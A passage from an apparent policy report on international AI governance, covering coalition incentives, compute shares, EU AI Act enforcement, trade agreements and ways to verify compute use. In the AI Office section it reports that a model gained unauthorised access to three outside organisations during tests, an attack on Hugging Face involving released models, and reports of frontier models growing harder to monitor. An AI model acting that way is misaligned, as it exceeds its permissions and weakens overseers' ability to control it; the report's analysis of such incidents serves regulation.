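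Smuggling weakens the penalty that holds a coalition together. If outsiders in the ten-state example could recover a third of what members deny them by smuggling, the penalty would fall from 0.7 to about 0.47 per member, and the coalition would need eight members instead of six.

Leakage can also make a threat to restrict trade more believable. Barrett argues that this happened with the treaty to protect the ozone layer, whose members had reason to restrict trade with outsiders because production would otherwise have moved to those countries. Similarly, a government whose developers are losing customers to a less careful foreign rival has a commercial motive to keep that rival's model out. The same motive could lead it to exclude a foreign model that is safe.

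### The fear of losing a race

Some states may stay out because they think complying would let a rival get ahead. This fear is harder to overcome than ordinary free-riding. In the ten-state example, a state that breaks the rules always saves 3, but in a race the gain from breaking them may grow as other states comply. If it grew by 0.7 for each state that complied, it would exactly cancel the penalty and no coalition would hold.

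American officials often describe AI as this kind of race. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this prediction while describing AI as a strategic contest with China. A government that sees AI this way will regard any time spent on testing as lost.

A lead over outsiders can give developers time for caution, but often only if they all follow the same rule. Suppose three American developers are a month apart and the nearest foreign rival is eight months behind them. Without a rule, the leader can spend only a month on extra tests before a domestic competitor catches up. If all three must run the same tests, they can spend several months on them and still be ahead of the foreign rival. A national law or a small coalition can therefore make time for much more testing even if no outsider cooperates.

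The leaders also have to know how large their lead is, and the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But if the common estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months is right, the gap between models is much smaller than the gap between chips. Governments that can't see what a rival is doing may also prepare for the worst and feel insecure even when their lead is safe.

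Another reason for democracies to stay ahead, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, is that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so catastrophe is more likely if they lead the race. But companies in democracies can hide failures too, as California alleges OpenAI did, so democracies still need rules that make companies disclose them.

### Coalitions with and without the United States

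*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of AI computing power at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. The American and Chinese figures are the same as the UN panel's and match a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI of the performance of large chip clusters. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data instead. By that estimate, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

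The American share may be rising. It reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are less powerful on average.

All the Chinese figures are uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent by electricity use but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound. Estimates for Europe vary less and are around 5 percent.

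The table adds up these shares for several possible coalitions. The columns use different methods, so differences between them don't show a trend. In the 2026 column, the figures for the United States and China come from Epoch AI, and the figure for Europe comes from Europe 2031.

| Coalition | Share, 2025 estimate | Share, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU or Europe alone | 5% | about 5% |
| Every state except the United States and China | 10% | about 18% |
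| United States and EU or Europe | 80% | about 77% |
| Every state except China | 85% | about 90% |
| United States and China | 90% | about 82% |

For risks that add up, a coalition is much more effective if it includes the United States. A coalition of the United States and the EU would cover about as much of the field as eight of the ten developers in the earlier accident example, where common rules cut expected accidents by 40 percent. A coalition of all states except the two leading ones would be closer to the single-developer case, where the cut was 5 percent.

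For weakest-link risks, a small share of the world's computing power can be enough to cause serious trouble. Abecassis and colleagues count computing power equal to 231,000 H100s in China in October 2025. At the realistic speed used earlier for the H100, these chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 13 days. The chips have many owners and are in different places, so no single developer could use them all at once. But a coalition of every state except China would still leave out a country that can train very powerful models, so an agreement on misuse needs to include both the United States and China.

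The ten-state example also shows why the largest state matters so much. If one state holds seven of the ten shares and three small states hold one each, the large state alone can deny a small outsider 7 × 0.7 = 4.9. That is more than the 3 the outsider saves by staying out, so all three small states will join. If the large state stays out, a small member that leaves loses only 1.4, less than the 3 it saves, and the coalition falls apart. The three small states together can deny the large one only 2.1, far too little to make it accept the cost of complying.

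The United States would therefore have to join for its own reasons, and one is that an accident at an American AI laboratory would probably hurt many Americans. Similarly, in Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price in proportion to its share of the world economy, because a larger country suffers more of the damage it causes. This reasoning supports a federal safety law whether or not other countries follow, and it also applies to China.

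Without either country, a coalition would have little direct control over frontier development. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so American companies may control some of the computers even on members' territory.

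Taiwan's chip factories could still give such a coalition some power, because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But Taiwan relies heavily on American military support and is unlikely to cut off American companies to enforce someone else's safety rules. Consumer protection is a more realistic aim, because each member can protect its own residents without controlling where developers train their models.

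## How a large market makes foreign companies follow its rules

Even if a government can't enter a foreign developer's laboratory, it can set conditions for selling to its citizens. Companies sometimes then meet those conditions worldwide. In 2022, for example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, presumably because making a separate European phone would have cost more than it saved.

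Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Bradford describes it as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*). Foreign legislatures sometimes copy EU laws too, as many did with the EU's 2016 privacy law. Scholars call adoption by companies the de facto Brussels effect and copying by legislatures the de jure Brussels effect. Either can happen without the other. A country might copy an EU law that companies obey only in Europe, or companies might change their products worldwide while no other legislature acts.

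### Bradford's conditions and general-purpose AI

Bradford lists five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, stricter rules than elsewhere, customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, and products that are costly to split into regional versions. General-purpose AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The EU has about 450 million consumers, but some companies depend on them more than others. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which equals 15 percent of EU sales for a large developer that makes 20 percent of its turnover in the EU, and 75 percent for one that makes only 4 percent there. A fine based on worldwide turnover therefore puts heavy pressure on companies that need the European market, but gives companies with few European customers a reason to leave.

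The EU still has little capacity to enforce its rules. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before then, the EU had waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now order such access, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, but a small office can examine only a few models closely at once.

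EU rules for frontier models are stricter than most, but they are less unusual than they were because California also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York soon will. A company that publishes a framework may be responding to California's law as much as to the EU's.

The condition about customers fits AI well. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, confirms that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves its laboratory to Dubai must still comply if it wants to sell its model in Germany. Open-weight models are the main gap, because Europeans can download them from foreign sites even if the developer never offers them in Europe.

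Whether a company can split its product depends on what the rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that separate versions cost more if they must diverge early in development. Suppose a developer could comply with each of three rules either in Europe alone or worldwide:

| What the rule requires | Cost of complying in Europe only | Cost of complying worldwide | Cheaper choice |
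|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving some data out of training | €1 billion for a second training run | €300 million in lost sales | One version everywhere |
| Blocking a popular feature | €5 million for a regional filter | €300 million in lost sales | A separate European version |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | €50 million | €50 million | The same test serves everyone |

Safety tests matter most for frontier risks, and tests required in one market often benefit people in others. If a developer tests a model for the EU and sells the same model in Brazil, Brazilians also benefit when it fixes the faults it finds. But the developer could also respond to a bad result by adding safeguards only in Europe, or by not releasing the model there. Apple made a similar regional choice in 2024, when new EU competition rules required it to allow rival app stores on iPhones and it did so only in the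 EU.

### One developer's path through the AI Act

Suppose a Canadian company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens and sell it in Europe. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The company knows this before training starts, so its two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall months before release.

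The company must also appoint a representative in the EU. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the summary is public, it also helps people outside Europe, such as Canadian authors.

A company that provides a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes these duties specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. They have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption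 of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

A smaller model can come under the same duties. The expert panel can alert the Commission to a model by a simple majority vote, and the Commission can then designate it as posing systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This partly corrects the weakness of a compute threshold, if the experts learn about the model in time.

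In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, including the duties of model developers, which had applied for almost a year. The table combines information from the guide with dates from Yicai (2026), a Chinese business outlet.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
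|---|---|---|
| Notification, documentation, copyright policy and training summary | 2 August 2025 | Still in force |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Still in force |
| Fines and other powers over model developers | 2 August 2026 | Took effect on schedule |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
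| Duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants | 2 December 2027 | 16-month delay |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 12-month delay |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That should make enforcement more consistent, since national authorities have been slow to organise. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point.

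### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

If the Canadian company doesn't seem to be complying with the rules, the AI Office will probably start with a technical compliance dialogue, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If that fails, the Commission can use its formal powers, which include fining the company and telling it to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

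The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators get access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. They can also inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. When it chooses outside experts, the Commission has to consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in the past 12 months.

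In an urgent case, the Commission can provisionally keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Otherwise, the company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can ask to see the evidence. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. These procedures protect companies from arbitrary decisions far better than Washington's case-by-case interventions did in June 2026, but they also delay a final decision.

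The first real case arose from the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

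OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

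The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, four months into enforcement, it had fined neither company. It had only sent them requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is about whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover either incident. The people who told Bloomberg about the planned investigations said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's case may be easier for the Commission than it first looks, because OpenAI had already released one of the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI offered Sol in the EU, it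 was already required to give the Commission a risk assessment for that model.

If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same weakness as other rules that apply only once a model is on sale. The Commission could still use the incidents as evidence that the developer's released models need closer examination.

### What companies and other states did

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025.

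These signatures are only modest evidence for the Brussels effect, because Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own before the Code existed. The Code may have done more to keep such promises in place than to create them. A company can drop a voluntary promise without a legal penalty, as Anthropic did, but a company that abandoned the Code's safety measures would still have to meet the Act's duties.

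Companies have also delayed products in Europe or withheld them. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months late, in April 2025. In September 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that handle images under a licence that excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models.

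The disputes in these cases were mainly about privacy or competition law, so they don't show much about the AI Act's drawbacks. But the cases show that companies can fairly easily withhold a general-purpose model or feature from one region. The delays left Europeans without some useful products for a time but gave regulators time to ask questions. Google, for instance, launched Bard in the EU only after talks with Ireland's privacy regulator.

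In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that companies would adopt parts of the EU's AI rules outside the EU, and that other governments would copy parts of them into law. They wrote a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's original draft of the AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to apply EU standards worldwide to their high-risk systems. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2027 and 2028.

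Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, however, predicted a limited Brussels effect, and a later scholarly article, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argued that the idea may overstate the Act's influence abroad. The effect so far has been mixed. Large developers accept European documentation and testing duties for models they sell worldwide, but they readily release products in some regions and not others.

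Legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. Its threshold for extra safety duties is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. Vietnam passed a law based on levels of risk in December 2025, while Japan chose a law without penalties. Privacy Laws & Business describes a Chilean bill as also emulating the Act.

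South Korea's law may become a model for other governments, particularly those that want some of the EU's structure without its heavy fines. IGCC's *For the future of AI governance, look to Asia* predicts that South Korea and Japan will make the most consequential decisions about AI governance for at least the next 18 months.

### American trade pressure

The Brussels effect depends on companies following EU rules because they want European customers. A powerful home government can make a company less willing to comply by threatening Europe on its behalf. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Stan reports that Trump also threatened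 tariffs after the EU fined Google.

The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed at that level, each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5 billion a year. That is more than eight times the maximum AI Act fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The tariff would also fall on carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and they would press their own governments to settle.

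Even so, it is hard to show that American pressure weakened the AI Act. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties a few days before Lutnick's demand, and European companies had also been asking for a delay. The duties for frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies, stayed in the law after the amendments and became enforceable on time. If American pressure had decided the outcome, those duties would have been the obvious ones to delay.

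Pressure could affect enforcement more than legislation, because an office can close a case quietly or settle for a promise. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of whether it does. European leaders hope for less pressure since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But a president can still impose some tariffs without a new vote in Congress.

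### AI rules in trade agreements

Governments can also spread rules by writing them into binding trade agreements. Each government consents to the terms and risks losing trade benefits if it breaks them. This kind of penalty can hold a coalition together. Trade agreements also suit mid-sized countries whose own markets are too small to set a worldwide standard.

The 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) may become an important case. Its members began negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in 2023. In October 2025 they announced that they had settled most of the text and aimed to sign it in 2026. The agreement deals mainly with matters such as online trade, electronic payments and cross-border data flows, but it also covers cooperation on emerging technologies, including AI. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that blocs like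 ASEAN are moving fast enough to establish lasting rules while superpower rivalry delays global ones.

Binding AI rules would be a departure for ASEAN, which has usually relied on consensus and voluntary guidance. Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN’s AI governance approach* explains that this approach lets countries with very different economies and political systems move at their own pace. The drawback is that a company selling across the region may face several sets of expectations. Singapore, for example, has built its own testing toolkit, AI Verify, and Malaysia has set up a national AI office. Turobov (2025) takes a more favourable view in *ASEAN’s AI ‘Third Way’ is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* and sees the region's patient policymaking as a source of influence between Washington and Beijing.

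A binding agreement can still contain a weak promise about AI. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, the parties "shall endeavour to promote" frameworks for the responsible use of AI. A government would break that promise only if it did almost nothing. The ASEAN agreement will affect frontier developers only if its members accept specific duties, such as sharing incident reports by a deadline.

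Trade agreements can also restrict AI rules. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars each country from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software there. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation, so inspecting it after an accident would probably be lawful, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before release might violate the agreement.

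Large states also use trade deals to influence other countries' rules. Malaysia's deal with the United States, signed in October 2025, requires Malaysia to consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement that endangers essential American interests. If other ASEAN members made similar promises, the United States could influence the region's AI rules without joining the regional agreement.

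### Recognising different rules

Countries with different laws can sometimes accept each other's rules as they are. Under an approach called functional equivalence, a regulator asks whether a foreign rule achieves the same result as its own, even if it requires different steps. Suppose Japan has government staff test models for hacking ability, while Singapore licenses private laboratories to do it. If both methods reliably catch the same dangerous models, each country could accept the other's results.

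If ten countries each require a separate test that costs €5 million, a developer pays €50 million to sell in all of them, but only €5 million if they all recognise a single test. Negotiating in pairs would take 45 agreements, one for each pair of countries, which is a good reason to put recognition into a regional trade agreement. California's SB 53 already includes a version of recognition. It allows state officials to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own.

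But if one country in the group runs lax tests, developers can get their approval there and sell everywhere else. Even close partners can struggle to establish that their rules are equivalent. The EU's privacy law allows companies to send personal data freely to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent", but the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Companies that had relied on them had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

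Equivalence is even harder to judge for frontier AI because experts disagree about what a good test is. In 2023, Singapore and the United States compared Singapore's toolkit with an American risk management framework and published a guide showing which requirements correspond. Such a guide saves companies paperwork, but two tests with the same description can differ in how many dangerous models they catch. Regulators could check for this by running the same models through both testing systems, including some models with known dangerous abilities. They would have to repeat this as models changed, and each country would need enough access to the other's laboratories to notice if standards slipped.

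## How states could check each other's compliance

A regulator that accepts another country's safety tests has to know that the tests took place and that the company then sold the model it had tested. Verification, which means checking whether a state or company is following agreed rules, is fairly easy inside one country, where officials can search an office and question staff under oath. It is much harder between countries, because a government can keep foreign inspectors out and may itself be breaking the rules.

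### What inspectors could check

AI rules can cover five things, which leave different kinds of evidence:

- Chips: who owns them and where they are. Inspectors can use sales records, serial numbers and the chips themselves.
- Training runs: how much compute and what data went into a model. The evidence is in logs, code and copies of the model saved during training.
- Model properties: whether a model can, for example, help someone design a virus. Someone has to run the model to find out.
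- Deployment: how many copies are running, for whom and with what safeguards.
- Safety procedures: whether the developer carried out its risk reviews and protected the model from theft. Inspectors need documents and people to question.

Model properties and deployment matter most for safety, but chips are by far the easiest to count. Few companies can make them, and a frontier developer needs thousands for months. At the speed used earlier for the H100, 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips perform:

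10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

An owner of 100 such chips would need about eight years to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors can therefore leave small owners alone unless many of them pool their chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tracking compute, and only for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. It rejects tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, and code and data, which take up so little space that searching for them would be very intrusive. The paper acknowledges one drawback of its approach, that a frontier model might be dangerous even if someone runs only a few copies.

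### Why compute becomes a weaker measure

Better training methods make any fixed compute limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. The same 10,000 chips could then train it in just over three days, and 1,100 chips could do it in a month. Faster chips would shorten these times further.

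Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't hold back a given AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced developers, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limiting chip production could give states more time, but Baker and colleagues expect it to be costly.

Developers also need a great deal of compute to run models after training them, and a limit on training doesn't cover this use. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for a model with 400 billion parameters. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, 10,000 chips could produce 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Those agents might be answering customers' questions, attacking a bank or doing the research for the next model, and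 an inspector couldn't tell which by counting the chips.

One response is to track what compute is used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by shifting compute away from capabilities research, which makes models more capable. A company would log every job with its chip-hours, user and, where relevant, the model and data involved. It would sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without the policy. With the policy, it takes 20 percent and customers get 51 percent.

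Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, auditors could easily distinguish a company that had cut capabilities research to 20 percent of its compute from one still at 66 percent. But a company with a million chips could have 60,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days, so the method would be far too loose to enforce a ban on individual large training runs.

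Some experiments are also hard to categorize. One that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but gives companies a reason to do less safety research of that kind.

### Six layers of verification

The system that Baker and colleagues describe begins with declarations. Every owner or user of a large computing cluster would report, confidentially, what it has and what it does with it. Inspectors would then try to confirm four claims:

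- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large cluster that they haven't declared.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would detect a false log 90 percent of the time but a hidden cluster only 30 percent of the time, a careful violator will hide a cluster, and the whole system will catch that violator about 30 percent of the time.

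Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could test all four claims on its own.

| Layer | What the inspector sees | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Model, code and data, if the protection fails | Commercial versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
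| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Model and data, if the device leaks | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus repeats of some declared work | Little from the sensors, much more from the repeated work | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Whatever those staff know | Could start with little preparation |
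| Staff interviews | Answers, and contradictions between them | Trade secrets that come up in questioning | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can collect | Potentially anything, without the other side's consent | States already do it |

The chip layer relies on two features. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software, so the approved software can keep an accurate record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. For example, a developer supplies an encrypted model and an inspector supplies encrypted test questions. Both read the testing program beforehand, and the chip runs only that program. A digital signature confirms where the result came from, and the inspector might learn only whether the model passed.

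The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has already used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A rival government would have the chips in its own buildings and years to study them. China would also have to trust an American chip designer, or the United States would have to trust Huawei.

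Network taps avoid some of that problem because both governments could examine the device before anyone installed it. In a large training run, thousands of chips share one calculation and constantly exchange intermediate results, so the traffic between them reveals a lot about the job. Engineers could fit some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

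States should combine layers of verification mainly because the layers fail for different reasons. An engineer can still report a violation if a monitoring chip is flawed, and a sealed power meter still gives an accurate reading if the staff are loyal to their government. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one would expose it. Real layers are not fully independent, because a government that can intimidate its engineers can probably also order them to falsify logs.

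More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six produced a false alarm in 5 percent of years, a compliant state would face at least one in about 26 percent of years. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a gradual response that begins with a request for clarification. A focused investigation could follow, then more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the suspect cluster.

Inspection systems can cause harm, for example by exposing trade secrets or concentrating power. A chip feature that can report a violation might also let someone switch the chip off, which would alarm any country that depends on foreign chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

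### Physical access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about what states could do soon. They agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but argue that states can often make up for its absence by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a treaty that strict would need such checks from the start.

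Rivals have accepted intrusive visits before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and the Soviet Union and then Russia kept inspectors at a plant in Utah. But both governments already wanted the treaty. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume strong political will, which the United States and China currently lack.

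Their claim is most convincing for rules about hardware. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. They could still run a model, because sending text to users takes little bandwidth. But they couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run, which requires exchanging far more data. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment and keep monitoring it, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The owner would have to give up large training runs at that site, including harmless ones.

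Physical access helps much less with checking compliance with rules about what a model can do. The racks and cables in a data hall look the same to an inspector whether the chips are being used to model proteins or to practise cyberattacks. To tell the difference, inspectors need access to the computations themselves, which developers and governments least want to give.

### Chip registries and data centre inspections

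A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly split one training run across several distant sites. The chip supply chain is also concentrated enough to monitor.

New chips would be fairly easy to register, but chips already sold would be harder, and smuggled chips harder still. A registry that relied on legal sales records would miss nearly all the chips that smugglers have brought into China. Inspectors could account for more of the missing chips by asking each state to declare its whole stock and comparing the total with factory output, but they might never account for all of them.

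Once they have a declared stock, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and they check *n* at random, the chance of noticing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 100 chips were gone, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. Sampling is therefore good at finding the large diversions that matter for frontier training, if the inspectors choose the sample themselves.

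States could also check where chips are between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the trip in both directions. This can be enough to establish which country a chip is in without revealing its address. The method depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If the method required new hardware, it would also take a long time to cover the world's existing chips.

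Data centre inspections can catch problems that a registry misses, such as unregistered chips in a declared building. Satellite images and power records provide further clues. With servers and cooling, 10,000 H100 chips use about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 11,000 American homes. An ordinary industrial site can use that much too, so high power use is only a reason to look more closely. This clue will become weaker because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity.

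Ownership records expose much less than model code does. They could still help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can use compute accounting to try to show that a data centre had no spare capacity for a forbidden job. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors can confirm 6.5 million hours of declared work and 0.5 million hours when chips were idle or under repair. At the speed assumed earlier, the remaining 0.2 million unexplained hours could supply about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far below 10²⁵ FLOP, but 35 data centres with the same gap could reach it together. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps across everything a country or company owns.

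Inspectors can confirm declared work by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data and code used between those points. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer has divided the run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time. Checking a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in this way would take 1,000 chips about 17 days.

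The check has to tolerate small differences, because running the same program twice can give slightly different numbers. Researchers also need better ways to recognise data and code designed to make a false declaration look genuine.

The larger obstacle is finding somewhere to run the checks. The developer has to hand over its model, data and code, so both sides must be sure that the inspectors' computers won't leak them and that the other side hasn't tampered with the result. Scher and Thiergart call such jointly trusted infrastructure "a tall order". But it needs far fewer chips than frontier training, so two governments could build and guard a small centre together.

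### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects need many people, and some of them will know if their employer breaks the rules. A whistleblower programme gives them a confidential channel, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. The channel can be limited to inspectors, so that an engineer can report a forbidden training run without publishing the method behind it. Interviews also draw on what employees know, but inspectors choose whom to ask and can compare the answers.

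Insiders have exposed weapons programmes that inspectors were struggling to uncover. Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq then admitted that its biological weapons programme was much larger than it had declared, and gave UN inspectors a large collection of documents.

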